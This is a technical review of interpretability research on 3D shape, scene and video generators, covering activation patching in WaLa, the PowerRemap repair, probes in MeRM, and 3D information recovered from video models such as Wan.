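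The failure was almost as easy to predict despite the narrower gap. Given one cloud that broke and one that didn't, ranking them by Riesz energy is correct at least 98% of the time, and ranking them by the change in the conditioning is correct at least 97% of the time. The encoder seems to transmit the problem rather than create or remove it. It doesn't transmit the energy itself, since a linear probe couldn't recover the energy from the conditioning (R² between −0.18 and 0.09), although a similar probe could predict whether the surface would break.

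### Copying activations from a good run into a bad one

Plattner and colleagues then used activation patching across layers and denoising steps. They ran the model on the even cloud and on the cloud at ρ = 0.4, starting both runs from the same noise. They then copied activations one at a time from the first run into the second and counted the pieces in the output.

The conditioning enters at two points in each of 32 blocks at each of eight steps, or 512 places in all. Replacing the activation at 511 of them left the surface broken. The exception was the output of cross-attention in block 4 (the fifth block, since numbering starts at 0) at the first step. Replacing it restored a sphere at least as accurate as the one from the even cloud.

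A wider scan patched 19 activations in every block at every step, for a total of 4,864 patches, and repeated them for three initial noises. No patch to self-attention worked. At the first step, replacing the whole residual stream worked only from the input of block 4 onwards, and replacing the output of a single component after block 4 never worked. The failure therefore seems to become established in the residual stream at block 4 and persist through later blocks.

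In the scan, patches around the MLPs in the first and last blocks also reconnected the surface at several later steps, but the resulting spheres were slightly smaller and less regular than those from the patch at block 4.

The success criterion may also make block 4 look more exceptional than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda (*How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024) warn that a pass-or-fail measure can single out one contributor among many because it pushes the result over a threshold. A patch that reduces 144 pieces to 20 would count as a failure here. Reporting how far each patch moves the breaking point along the path from good cloud to bad would show whether other places in the model contribute.

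### Why the reverse experiment does not break the sphere

Plattner and colleagues copied the activation at block 4 from the bad run into the good one, and the sphere stayed whole, which suggests that this activation is not enough to cause the failure. They repeated the full scan in this direction, and no cross-attention output at any block or step broke the sphere.

Three results from the first denoising step help to explain why:

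| Activation replaced | Good value in the bad run | Bad value in the good run |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering block 4 | Repairs the surface | Surface stays whole |
| Cross-attention output of block 4 | Repairs the surface | Surface stays whole |
| Residual stream leaving block 4 | Repairs the surface | Surface breaks |

Heimersheim and Nanda call this kind of pattern an OR gate. A good incoming stream or a good cross-attention output is enough to keep the surface whole, so restoring either one repairs it. The surface breaks only when both are bad, as they are when the researcher copies the stream leaving block 4.

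Plattner and colleagues instead propose that the remaining steps pull the run back towards a sphere because they still receive good conditioning. This may contribute, but those steps don't restore the sphere when the stream leaving block 4 is bad. Copying both the incoming stream and the cross-attention output from the bad run, while changing nothing else, would directly test the OR gate.

WaLa also produced a connected surface when the output of this cross-attention layer was set to zero, probably because the conditioning still enters through 31 other cross-attention layers and 32 modulation layers. A successful patch at block 4 may therefore work mainly by removing something harmful, and it doesn't show that the good activation contains something essential about the sphere.

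### Removing twenty directions

To find the harmful part, Plattner and colleagues compared the output of this layer in the two runs. Let Y_good and Y_bad be the outputs, each a matrix with one row per token, and let D = Y_bad − Y_good be the drift between them. If the columns of V are the m strongest directions in D, from a singular value decomposition, then

Y_new = Y_bad − D V Vᵀ

removes the drift along those directions and leaves the rest of the activation alone. They tested this edit with 100 initial noises. Removing five directions repaired none of the surfaces, ten repaired 76, and twenty repaired all 100, with the same accuracy as the good run to four decimal places.

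They compared this edit with four others:

- **Random directions:** subtract a change of the same strength, along random directions at right angles to the twenty.
- **Shrinking:** scale down the whole activation by the same total amount.
- **Noise:** add random noise of the same total size.
- **Own strongest directions:** keep only the twenty strongest directions of the activation itself and discard the rest.

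The first three are matched controls. The fourth isn't matched in size, but it tests whether the drift is just the weak part of the activation. At four settings of m, including 20, these edits repaired none of the surfaces in 3,200 runs.

The controls show that an arbitrary disturbance of this size does not repair the surface. They show less about which part of the drift matters, because the random directions and the noise add a second disturbance while leaving the original drift in place. Removing twenty weaker directions of the drift would be a closer comparison. Removing all 1,152 directions is identical to the original patch, which already repairs the surface, so the new finding is that removing twenty is enough.

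The harmful part was easier to isolate in Make-A-Shape, which has only eight cross-attention layers. Without an edit, 25 of 100 runs at ρ = 0.5 gave a connected surface. Keeping only the five or ten strongest directions of the corresponding activation raised this to 99, while removing the strongest directions lowered it to between 4 and 8. The failure in this model therefore comes from the weak directions, and removing the strong ones discards information it needs.

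### Spectral entropy tracks the failure without causing it

Before testing directions, Plattner and colleagues had looked for a single number that would summarise what was wrong with the activation. They chose spectral entropy, which measures how evenly an activation's strength is spread over its directions. If the singular values are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σ σⱼ².

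For singular values of 10, 5 and 1, the shares pᵢ are 0.794, 0.198 and 0.008, and the entropy is 0.54. The entropy would be 0 if only one singular value were nonzero, and 1.10 if all three were equal.

At block 4, the entropy rose smoothly as the cloud moved from good to bad, and it stayed at the healthy level when they patched the activation. This made it look like a possible cause, and the version of the paper from February 2026 describes the link as causal. The directional edits contradict that:

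| Edit to WaLa's activation, with m = 20 | Entropy afterwards | Surfaces repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the drift directions | 1.613 | 100% |
| Keep its own strongest directions | 1.582 | 0% |
| Shrink uniformly | 1.639 | 0% |
| Subtract along random directions | 1.779 | 0% |
| Add noise | 1.884 | 0% |

Shrinking the activation scales every singular value equally, so it leaves the entropy at its unedited value of 1.639. The successful edit barely lowered the entropy, while keeping only the activation's own strongest directions lowered it further but repaired nothing. Entropy rises with the failure because the drift adds strength in new directions, but reducing it helps only if the edit affects the right directions.

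### PowerRemap

The entropy nevertheless led to a practical repair. Removing the drift requires a good run for comparison, which someone with a single sparse scan doesn't have. PowerRemap needs only the activation itself. It keeps the directions and changes each singular value to

σ′ = σ_max (σ / σ_max)^γ,

where σ_max is the largest singular value and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, the values 10, 5 and 1 become 10, 2.5 and 0.1. The strongest direction stays the same, the weaker ones shrink, and the entropy falls from 0.54 to 0.22.

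Plattner and colleagues applied it to the objects that the adversarial search had broken:

| Model | Dataset | Broken shapes | Repaired by PowerRemap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaLa | GSO | 926 | 910 (98.3%) |
| WaLa | SimJEB | 352 | 344 (97.7%) |
| Make-A-Shape | GSO, subset | 130 | 110 (84.6%) |
| Make-A-Shape | SimJEB, subset | 30 | 25 (83.3%) |

For WaLa they used γ = 100 throughout. For Make-A-Shape they tried ten values of γ between 1.05 and 2 on each shape and counted a success if any of them worked, so a single fixed value would probably succeed less often. A surface counts as repaired if it is in one piece, even if its shape is wrong. The search also stops at the smallest shift that breaks the surface, where repair may be easiest.

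On the sphere, where the team also measured accuracy, PowerRemap repaired all six runs. Simpler remedies repaired none. Adding noise at each denoising step failed in all 96 attempts, and starting from new initial noise failed in all 24.

The reason PowerRemap works on WaLa is less clear. With γ = 100, a singular value at 95% of the largest shrinks to 0.6% of the largest, so PowerRemap should nearly match keeping only the strongest direction. But when Plattner and colleagues kept only that direction in a separate experiment, they repaired 62 of 100 surfaces, with lower accuracy than PowerRemap. The two edits should behave alike unless the leading directions are almost equally strong. Since zeroing the output also reconnects the surface, part of PowerRemap's success on WaLa may come from removing most of a harmful signal.

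PowerRemap also worked at two earlier places in the first step where copying in the good activation had not, the cross-attention output of block 3 and the MLP of block 0. It must therefore do something there other than restore the good activation. Make-A-Shape is easier to interpret because its typical successful exponents, about 1.05 to 1.10, change the activation only slightly. With γ = 1.1, the values 10, 5 and 1 become 10, 4.7 and 0.8.

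### Does denoising reach a fork?

The localisation shows where the failure enters but does not explain why a gradual change in the activation leads to an abrupt change in the surface. Plattner and colleagues propose that the denoising process passes through a bifurcation, a point where one stable outcome splits into two. The idea comes from *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023), which describes denoising as a ball rolling over a landscape that changes shape as the noise decreases. The landscape starts with a single valley, which later splits, and the ball ends up in one branch or the other.

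The simplest version has one coordinate m, which changes over denoising time s according to

dm/ds = −r m − u m³, with u > 0.

While r is positive, m returns to zero from either side, so small differences disappear. When r becomes negative, zero is no longer stable, and two resting points appear at m = ±√(−r/u), the form given in *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (2026). With r = −1 and u = 1, a run that starts at 0.01 ends near 1, and one that starts at −0.01 ends near −1. On this account, one resting point leads to a sphere and the other to fragments, and the drift at block 4 determines which one WaLa approaches.

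Three observations fit this explanation. Across 100 initial noises, the share of broken surfaces rose steadily with ρ, although the change was sudden for any single noise. When Plattner and colleagues plotted 1,000 runs in two dimensions, the runs stayed together for the first step and separated at the second. They also estimated the landscape along a curve between a run that produced a sphere and one that produced fragments, and found one valley that later split into two.

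This evidence is weaker than the patching results. Any model that turns similar inputs into two very different shapes must separate them at some point, so a split between two such runs is not surprising. The sphere and the fragments also aren't mirror images of each other, unlike the two outcomes in the equation, so the symmetry is at best approximate. At ρ = 0.4, the plot of 1,000 runs contained both outcomes, but all 100 unedited runs in the directional experiments broke, which suggests that the two experiments used different set-ups.

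The noise experiment is a more demanding test. If a run is balanced between two valleys when they form, random noise at that moment should sometimes change which one it enters. Plattner and colleagues added strong noise at the step where they estimated the split, and the average number of pieces fell only from 145 to 143. They argue that the run had already built up a bias towards fragments, which random noise was unlikely to reverse. This explanation fits the patching results, which place the decisive change in the first step, but it also means that the fork they observed comes after that change. A stronger test would use the equation to predict in advance how large an edit at block 4 has to be to change the outcome.

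### What made the search possible

Plattner and colleagues could measure the success of thousands of patches exactly and automatically by counting pieces, without labels or a trained probe. Unlike the words in a sentence, points can slide along a surface by any amount, so the researchers could compare two runs that had the same surface and initial noise and differed only in the spacing of the points. WaLa's open weights and eight denoising steps kept an exhaustive search feasible, and its conditioning passes through a known set of layers.

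The same features limit how far the findings extend. The most detailed scans used a single shape, the sphere. Make-A-Shape and WaLa share some of their developers and both generate shapes from wavelets, so Make-A-Shape is not an independent check on WaLa. Plattner and colleagues found where a reconstruction goes wrong, but they did not establish which geometric features the important directions represent or how WaLa represents a successful reconstruction.

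Applying the method to a whole room would require a different measure of success, because a reconstructed room can be in one piece but have a chair in the wrong place, and a correct reconstruction can contain many separate objects. A researcher would need a score for the particular error, such as the chair's distance from its true position. They would also need two nearly identical inputs that produce different scores.

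## Marble and other generators with explicit 3D output: does a readable scene mean a readable model?

Plattner and colleagues could count WaLa's fragments because the model outputs an explicit surface. Marble similarly exports whole scenes as geometry that anyone can open and measure. This makes the scene readable, but the network that produced it may be no easier to understand.

### What Marble exports

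In Gaussian splatting, each splat has a position, size, orientation, opacity and colour. To draw a pixel, a renderer sorts the splats along the line of sight from front to back and adds up their colours,

C = Σ cᵢ αᵢ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁),

where cᵢ is the colour of splat i and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. A red splat with an opacity of 0.6 in front of a solid white one gives 60% red and 40% white.

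*Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces* lists two kinds of mesh that Marble also exports. A physics engine uses the simplified collider meshes to determine where objects begin and end, and the high-quality meshes are detailed enough for artists to edit.

### 3D as code

*3D as code* (World Labs, 2026) argues that 3D should be the shared interface for spatial AI, as source code is for software. A language model asked to sort a million numbers could try to write out the sorted list, but it does better to write a sorting program, which people can read, test and rerun. World Labs compares writing out the list to generating each frame from past frames and the latest action, which leaves the state of the world only in the model's activations. For such a model, kicking a ball and deleting a wall are the same kind of input. The company prefers systems with separate parts for tracking what exists, applying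 the rules for how it changes, and drawing the result.

This argument is about what people and other software can do with the output. A person can check a 3D scene without learning how the model generated it, just as a programmer can check that a sorting program works without learning how a language model came up with it.

Not all of World Labs' models follow this design. RTFM, announced in 2025, generated each frame directly from earlier ones with no explicit geometry, according to Radiance Fields. Atlas, which is due to power future versions of Marble, is a single transformer. World Labs says Atlas's splats come from a later conversion.

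### A proposal for interpretability

Soumia's blog post *Unlocking the Black Box in Space*, a response to World Labs, proposes that models like Marble suit mechanistic interpretability for three reasons. Exported splats would give researchers exact geometry to compare with activations. The boundaries between modules would be natural places to look for 3D information. And Chisel, a Marble feature that turns a rough layout of walls and blocks into a detailed scene, would let researchers change the geometry in a controlled way. The post presents no experiments.

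A splat export records the geometry the model produced, so it would supply the labels that generated video lacks. But different lists of splats can describe the same scene. Two identical red splats with an opacity of 0.5, one just behind the other, look the same as one with an opacity of 0.75, because 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A probe that fails to predict individual splats may therefore have missed only an arbitrary detail. Depth or surface position would be a safer target.

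World Labs' *Release notes* record that exported splats and meshes switched from the OpenCV coordinate convention to the OpenGL one. The usual conversion reverses the vertical and forward axes, so a point at (1, 0.5, 3) becomes (1, −0.5, −3). A researcher who mixed old and new exports without converting them would train a probe on contradictory labels.

Even with perfect labels, recovering geometry with a probe at the end of the network would tell us little, because the model's own decoder already turns those activations into geometry. It would be more useful to learn how early the geometry becomes readable, in what form, and whether later layers use it.

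Chisel changes the model's input, so on its own it shows only how the output responds. Its edits would be more useful as matched pairs for activation patching, such as two halls that differ only in the position of one wall. Patching requires access to the weights, as Soumia acknowledges for the mechanistic part of the proposal. Marble's weights are closed, and World Labs had not disclosed the model's architecture when it previewed Marble, according to TechTalks' *World Labs lays out its vision for world models with new Marble* (2025).

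Researchers do have the weights of some smaller generators that produce single objects, including TRELLIS, Step1X-3D and Hunyuan3D 2.0. *SpaceControl* (2025) describes a counterpart to Chisel for TRELLIS. The method encodes a user's rough geometry and feeds it into the stage that generates the object's shape, with a setting for how closely the result must follow that geometry. The experiments proposed for Marble are therefore already possible on a smaller scale.

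### Similar meshes from different computations

If explicit output made a network's computation readable, geometry should become steadily easier to decode towards the output. The probes in *MeRM* are a direct test, because the model's final output is a mesh. Its encoder learns to predict depth, surface orientation and object masks for each image before the later module merges the views. The probes' errors in position were as follows (layers numbered from 0):

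| Where the probe reads | Position error |
|---|---|
| Encoder, layer 0 | 0.164 |
| Encoder, layer 14 | 0.083 |
| Encoder, layer 19 | 0.143 |
| Encoder, layer 23 (last) | 0.097 |
| Merging module, block 0 | 0.079 |
| Merging module, block 1 | 0.041 |

Between layers 14 and 19, the error rose by 72%. MeRM's developers suggest that the later layers specialise in the encoder's training task. Yet that task includes depth, and because the model receives the camera positions as input, an accurate depth map is enough to calculate every position. The encoder's depth maps were off by only about 0.3% on average. It can therefore produce accurate geometry from activations in which position is harder to read with a probe than it was several layers earlier. The developers trained the probes on just 48 objects, so small differences between layers may not be reliable.

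The error may be lower in the merging module because the module receives extra inputs, even if it hasn't fused the views. Besides the encoder's tokens, it receives the image again and the camera ray for each pixel. If the encoder's last layers have kept depth but lost some detail about the rays, supplying the rays again would help a probe calculate positions without any merging. Probing the combined tokens just before the first block would show how much of the improvement comes from the added inputs.

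Another experiment in *MeRM* tested whether the encoder's readable outputs could replace its hidden tokens. The developers trained a version whose merging module received the predicted depth and orientation maps instead. The depth error of the final mesh rose from 0.37% to 0.69%, and the average error in surface orientation rose from 9.1 to 16.2 degrees. The tokens may contain useful information that the maps leave out, or the same information in a form that is easier to learn from. In either case, studying only the maps would miss part of what makes the model work.

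Models with the same kind of output can also work differently inside. MeRM's developers trained a comparable network end to end, without first teaching its encoder to predict depth. It still produced meshes, but they were smoother and less accurate than MeRM's. In the example they show, attention from one pixel in MeRM's encoder focused on the matching surface point in the other views, while in the end-to-end network it spread over patches that merely looked similar.

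MeRM comes in two versions. One has a token for each small cube of space near the surface, so a researcher knows which location each token represents. The other uses an unordered set of tokens with no assigned locations, which makes them harder to interpret. On a test set of 1,030 scanned objects, the unordered version had less than half the surface error of the other (0.110 against 0.238).

### A sparse dictionary for 3D shapes

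Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for structure without choosing in advance which quantity to look for. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, they studied Dora-VAE, a network that compresses a 3D object into 4,096 vectors, each tied to a point on the object's surface, and reconstructs the object from them. They trained an SAE with 512 units on these vectors, with an average of eight units active per vector.

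Most units responded to points in particular bands along one axis, even though three directions, one per axis, would be enough to represent continuous position. When Miao and colleagues gradually removed one unit's contribution, parts of the object disappeared and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding. Replacing one unit's direction with another's moved parts to a different region but preserved their local shape. These edits show that the decoder uses the directions, and the team concludes that the network represents position as a set of discrete regions.

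Two features of the set-up could produce the bands even if the network hadn't learned them. SAEs tend to split continuous quantities, and Dora-VAE receives positions as positional encodings, which often consist of waves that repeat across space, so the stripes may partly come from the input. One test that doesn't depend on the SAE would be to move a vector smoothly between the values for two neighbouring points and check whether the surface moves gradually or jumps.

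### What outputs can reveal without access to the inside

Explicit geometry allows some tests that don't require looking inside the model. In *Symmetry Matters*, Caytuiro and Sipiran (2025) examined eight point-cloud generators. They mirrored each generated airplane, car or chair through its central plane and measured the distance from its points to the nearest points in the mirror image, adjusted for the object's size. A smaller distance means a more symmetrical object.

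Real chairs in the ShapeNet training data scored 19.0 (in thousandths). Chairs generated by PVD and LION scored 27.8 and 27.1, while XCube's also scored 19.0. To test whether imperfect training data was the cause, Caytuiro and Sipiran retrained the models on objects they had made symmetrical by adding each one's mirror image. For chairs, only DiT-3D improved substantially, from 25.9 to 17.6. PVD and LION barely changed, and the other five got worse.

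The score also depends on how the points are sampled. The reported figures imply that the mirrored training chairs, which are symmetrical by construction, still scored about 17. The researchers resampled the points after mirroring, so most points no longer have an exact partner on the other side. A generator that spaces its points unevenly could score badly even if the underlying shape is symmetrical. The researchers resampled XCube's output to space its points evenly, which may have helped its score.

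They also reflected the random noise from which each diffusion model starts, reasoning that a model that had learned symmetry should then produce the mirrored object. None did so exactly. But a model could fail this test even if every object it produced was perfectly symmetrical. For example, it could turn one noise pattern into a symmetrical armchair and the reflected pattern into a symmetrical stool.

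The audit can show that generated objects differ from real ones on this measure and that more symmetrical training data usually doesn't eliminate the difference, but it can't identify the layer or denoising step responsible. Caytuiro and Sipiran make the same distinction, noting that they did no activation patching, ablation or circuit tracing.

### A world model that keeps its scene in a grid

A system called PERSIST has the design World Labs prefers, with separate parts for the state of the world and its appearance. In *Beyond Pixel Histories*, Garcin, Walker and colleagues (2026) trained it on 460 hours of play in Luanti, an open-source game similar to Minecraft. One network predicts a grid of 48 × 48 × 48 blocks around the player, and this grid persists when the player looks away. A second network predicts the camera, and a third draws the frame from the blocks that the camera would see.

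They compared it with Oasis, which uses only the most recent frames, and WorldMem, which also retrieves old frames from similar camera positions. The table gives the Fréchet Video Distance, which measures how much the statistics of generated videos differ from those of real ones (lower is better).

| System | First 200 frames | First 400 | First 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis | 409 | 687 | 875 |
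| WorldMem | 358 | not reported | not reported |
| PERSIST | 129 | 141 | 148 |
| PERSIST, given the true starting grid | 80 | 93 | 104 |

Human raters scored PERSIST's 3D consistency at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 1.9 for Oasis and 1.7 for WorldMem. Unlike the other two, PERSIST also learned from the game's true block data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from keeping a persistent grid.

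The grid helps interpretability mainly because researchers can edit it. When Garcin and colleagues paused the game, added trees or changed the terrain, and resumed, the new frames showed the changes. They also show water filling a cave out of view and later flowing onto the player. So researchers can tell without a probe what the scene contains and that the model uses it to generate frames.

The three networks around the grid are still opaque. Nobody has examined whether the first one predicts the water by applying something like a rule for flow or by recalling similar sequences. The grid also lacks the textures, lighting and particle effects, which the third network adds. That network reads recent frames as well as the grid, so some information about the scene may persist only in those frames.

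### Are layout and appearance separate inside a generator?

Soumia suggests that Marble may have learned to represent layout separately from appearance. If so, the two should occupy orthogonal sets of directions in activation space, and editing the layout should leave the appearance unchanged.

Right angles alone would be weak evidence. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are typically within about two degrees of perpendicular. The edit is the informative part. Suppose a researcher generates four halls from the same initial noise, narrow or wide and brick or wood. Let h be an activation for the narrow brick hall and g the corresponding activation for the wide wooden one. If P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the proposed layout directions, then

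h′ = h + P(g − h)

should produce a wide brick hall, and the researcher can compare it with the one that the model generated normally. The same edit with the appearance directions should produce a narrow wooden hall. An equally large edit in random directions should do neither, and the result should hold for halls and materials that played no part in finding the directions.

No published study appears to have run this test on Marble or any similar generator. The closest is *Vitality-Aware Compression for Efficient Image-to-Shape Diffusion Transformers* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which removed layers of TRELLIS one at a time to find which ones a smaller model could do without. TRELLIS works in two stages. The first decides which cells of a 64 × 64 × 64 grid the object occupies, and the second generates a short vector for each occupied cell, which a decoder turns into splats or a mesh.

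Removing layers from the second stage changed the texture but hardly affected the shape, with the shape error varying by only about 0.002 between layers. This matches half of the predicted separation mostly because of the design, in which the second stage can't change which cells are occupied. Removing layers from the first stage affected both shape and texture. The changes in appearance are hard to interpret, though, because Lee and colleagues measured them by comparing rendered images, which look different whenever the shape changes, even if the texture stays the same.

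Being able to control style doesn't show that a model separates it from layout either. *StyleSculptor* (2025) transfers style in TRELLIS by selecting features in its attention layers, but this could work even if those features also contain some layout information. A fairer test would use a generator that wasn't designed to separate the two. *UniLat3D* (2025) introduces one that adapts TRELLIS to generate shape and appearance together from a single compressed representation, so any separation in its activations would have to be learned.

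## Video generators: 3D structure in models trained only on pixels

Most video generators learn from images, videos and captions, without depth maps, camera positions or 3D shapes. If their activations contain 3D structure, it probably formed because it helped the network predict pixels. Probes have found a good deal of this structure, but there is much less evidence that the networks use it to generate the video.

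### Depth inside an image generator

Some of the earliest evidence comes from still images. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) studied Stable Diffusion, which denoises a compressed version of an image and then expands it into pixels. They generated images in 15 denoising steps and used two other networks to estimate the depth in each finished image and outline its main object. They trained linear probes at every self-attention layer and every step on 246 images and tested them on 371.

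By step 5, the probes could predict the finished image's depth map with an average error of 0.53, close to the 0.47 they reached at step 15. The error was at least 0.95 on a network with random weights, and 0.96 when the probe used the image decoder's activations for the half-denoised image at step 5. The denoising network therefore contained information about the final layout that was hard to extract from the half-denoised image.

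To test whether the network used this information, they changed its activations during the first few steps until the probe's output matched a shifted map. The shifts were 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, in images 512 pixels wide. They used the Dice score to measure how well the main object in the new image matched the shifted outline. For two outlines of equal area, this score is the share of the area that overlaps. The median score was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the unedited images. Similar edits to depth reduced the median error against the shifted depth map from 1.02 to 0.63.

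Chen and colleagues didn't compare these edits with random ones of the same size. That control is essential in experiments that measure damage. *From Edges to Depth* (2026), for example, compares the damage from removing a vision transformer's depth direction with the damage from removing ten random directions. The control matters less here, because a random edit is unlikely to move an object to the requested place.

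A bigger limitation is that the shifts moved objects across the picture without changing their distance, so a network that stored only a flat layout could also pass the test. In a few examples, the researchers did change distance. They added a copy of an object to the depth map, further back, and a second, more distant object appeared in the image. But they had already shrunk the copy's outline in the map to respect perspective, so the second object's smaller size doesn't show that the network applied perspective itself.

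### Camera motion in a video transformer

A video generator also has to keep the scene consistent as the camera moves. In *AC3D*, Bahmani, Skorokhodov and colleagues (2024) tested whether the camera's path could be predicted from the activations of a video transformer with 11.5 billion parameters and 32 blocks. They added noise at eight levels to 1,000 real videos and ran the network on them. For each block and noise level, they trained a linear probe on 900 of the videos to predict the camera's rotation and position in all 49 frames. On the other 100 videos, the probes' accuracy improved from about block 9 and was highest in blocks 13 to 21.

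Comparing blocks shows where a probe can most easily read camera motion, but not how much the network added to what a probe could get from the noisy video alone.

Bahmani and colleagues also measured when motion appears during generation. Slow changes across the frame, which are stronger when the camera moves, reached about 84% of their final strength in the first 10% of denoising. Finer motion, such as hand movements, took much longer to settle.

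The researchers used both findings to design a version that follows a requested camera path, supplying the path only during the first 40% of denoising and only to the first eight blocks. Supplying it to all 32 blocks left camera accuracy almost unchanged but made the videos less realistic, raising the Fréchet Video Distance from 111 to 120 on videos unlike the training data. This suggests that later blocks can get the camera information they need from earlier ones. However, the researchers added this camera signal and trained the model to follow it, so the result doesn't show that the original model uses the camera motion that the probes found.

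### A benchmark of 3D information

In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared several models using the same probe. They added noise to a real video, ran one denoising step with an empty text prompt, and recorded the activations at one layer, without having the model generate a video of its own.

The probe took the activations for four frames and passed them through four blocks, each applying attention within frames and then across them, as in VGGT. It predicted a depth map for each frame, a point map in the first camera's coordinate system, and the camera poses. The training targets came from VGGT, which received every frame of the video and so could estimate the geometry more accurately than from four frames.

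The scores can be compared with those of two reference models, DINOv2 and Fast3R. DINOv2 processes each frame alone, so its activations can't contain information that requires comparing frames. Fast3R learned to predict point maps from multiple images. Its training data included CO3Dv2, a collection of videos in which the camera circles a single object, but not DL3DV, which has larger and more cluttered scenes.

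Point errors in the table are multiplied by ten, and scenes are rescaled to a common size. The camera score is the same kind of pose score used to test VGGT's layers, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | DL3DV point error | DL3DV depth error | DL3DV camera score | CO3Dv2 point error | CO3Dv2 camera score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, one frame at a time | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 | 0.559 | 0.508 |
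| V-JEPA, a video encoder | 1.576 | 0.613 | 0.558 | 0.439 | 0.619 |
| CogVideoX | 1.748 | 0.608 | 0.486 | 0.485 | 0.569 |
| Aether, CogVideoX with 3D training | 1.566 | 0.574 | 0.527 | 0.501 | 0.571 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 1.306 | 0.445 | 0.607 | 0.391 | 0.643 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 | 0.284 | 0.736 |
| Fast3R, trained on 3D | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 | 0.262 | 0.769 |

Small networks, called probes, were trained to reconstruct scenes from the activations of Wan2.1-14B, a video generator, and Fast3R, a model built for reconstruction. The Wan probes beat the Fast3R probes on every measure for DL3DV and came close to them on CO3Dv2. This doesn't mean that Wan reconstructs scenes better than Fast3R, because the scores don't measure Fast3R's own predictions.

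VGGT's errors in the targets could also have favoured some models. The supplement to *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* therefore repeats the experiment on a smaller set of DL3DV scenes with targets from COLMAP, which doesn't use a learned 3D model. Wan still had the highest camera score, but its lead over Fast3R almost disappeared (0.553 against 0.549), while DINOv2 scored 0.124. COLMAP supplied positions for just 1–2% of pixels, so this experiment is a weak test of the point maps.

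### How much of the geometry does the probe compute?

Because this probe's attention spans all four frames, it can match points between images, unlike the probes that read DUSt3R one patch at a time. A good score might therefore mean that Wan contains a reconstruction, or that it contains information from which the probe builds one.

The DINOv2 control addresses the simplest version of this problem. If the probe could reconstruct a scene from any good description of the separate frames, it should have done well with DINOv2. On DL3DV, the probe estimated depth better with DINOv2 than with V-JEPA or CogVideoX, but with DINOv2 it was much worse at placing points in a common coordinate frame.

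The probe failed on DINOv2 even though DINOv2's activations can be matched well across views. When Huang and colleagues took points in one view of an object and looked for the most similar activation in another view, the matches were more accurate with DINOv2 than with the video generators. A few correct matches are enough to calculate a camera's pose, so in principle the probe had the information it needed. Its failure suggests that four blocks of attention, with this amount of training, can't easily turn matches into a reconstruction.

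The generators may have matched less well because random noise gives the same surface point different activations in different frames. Huang and colleagues also suggest that some of a video model's activations follow local motion, which can differ between frames at the same point. Among the generators, better matching went with better 3D predictions, but this relationship was weak across different kinds of model.

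The control doesn't show what information Wan contributes. Wan also processes the frames between the four that the probe reads, so its activations could contain the direction and speed of motion in each part of the image. A probe could combine this motion into camera poses even if Wan itself never estimated them. Giving the DINOv2 probe 16 frames instead of 4 raised its camera score only from 0.131 to 0.149 on a small set of scenes, though this doesn't fully test the possibility.

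DINOv2 is also much smaller than Wan, with 0.3 billion parameters against 14.4 billion. Size can't explain the whole gap, because V-JEPA has only 0.6 billion parameters and did far better than DINOv2 at placing points. A closer control would run Wan on each frame separately and train the same probe on the results. The difference from the normal run would measure how much Wan gains by exchanging information between frames.

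When Huang and colleagues halved the probe's width, the point error on DL3DV rose by 25% for Wan, 19% for DINOv2, 12% for Fast3R and 8% for V-JEPA. Wan still had the lowest error, but its larger increase suggests that its 3D information is harder to extract than Fast3R's.

### Why middle layers and a little noise work best

Huang and colleagues tried three layers and four noise levels for each generator. In every case, a middle layer gave the best result, together with what they call an early but not the first timestep. This term can mislead, because their numbering starts from the clean video. In many recent generators, the noisy input is

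x_t = (1 − t) x + t ε,

where x is the video, ε is random noise and t runs from 0 to 1. The best setting was a small t above zero. A model generating a video starts at t = 1, so it reaches that noise level near the end of the process.

The paper attributes the result to the difficulty of the task. With hardly any noise, the network can almost copy its input and has little need to work out the scene. With heavy noise, the input no longer shows which scene the video contains. Early layers may not yet have formed a description of the scene, while the last layers specialise in producing the pixels of each frame. These explanations are plausible but untested, because the experiment measured only where the probe does best. Combining several layers or noise levels did not improve on the best single choice.

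This finding is compatible with the evidence that layout and camera motion are determined at the start of generation. Huang and colleagues tested whether the probe could recover the geometry of a particular real video, which heavy noise hides from any network. During generation, there is no true scene to recover, so the network can form a layout while the input is still mostly noise, and that layout becomes part of the video.

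Geometry wasn't always easier to read from larger models. On a subset of CO3Dv2, the 14-billion-parameter Wan model had 23% lower point error than the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but it was also trained on extra high-quality data. The 5-billion-parameter CogVideoX model had 2% higher error than the 2-billion-parameter model.

Training on 3D data had mixed effects too. Aether started from CogVideoX and learned geometry mostly from large synthetic scenes. Its point error was 10% lower than CogVideoX's on the scenes of DL3DV but 3% higher on the objects of CO3Dv2.

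### Good geometry inside, inconsistent video outside

A network whose activations support an accurate reconstruction can still generate a scene whose geometry is inconsistent between frames. In *CausalAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this inconsistency in videos from Wan2.2, a later version of Wan. They estimated the scene's geometry from each video, projected points from one frame into others, and compared the projected positions with the observed ones. The average distance between them, called the reprojection error, was 8.4 pixels.

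The mismatch may arise partly because the probes never tested generation. Huang and colleagues used real videos, which show a single consistent scene, and the probes measure how well the network recovers that scene. During generation, the network has to produce a scene and keep it consistent. Activations that are excellent for recovering a scene could still be unreliable for generating one. Alternatively, the generator may estimate the geometry well at some layers but make little use of that estimate when producing the pixels.

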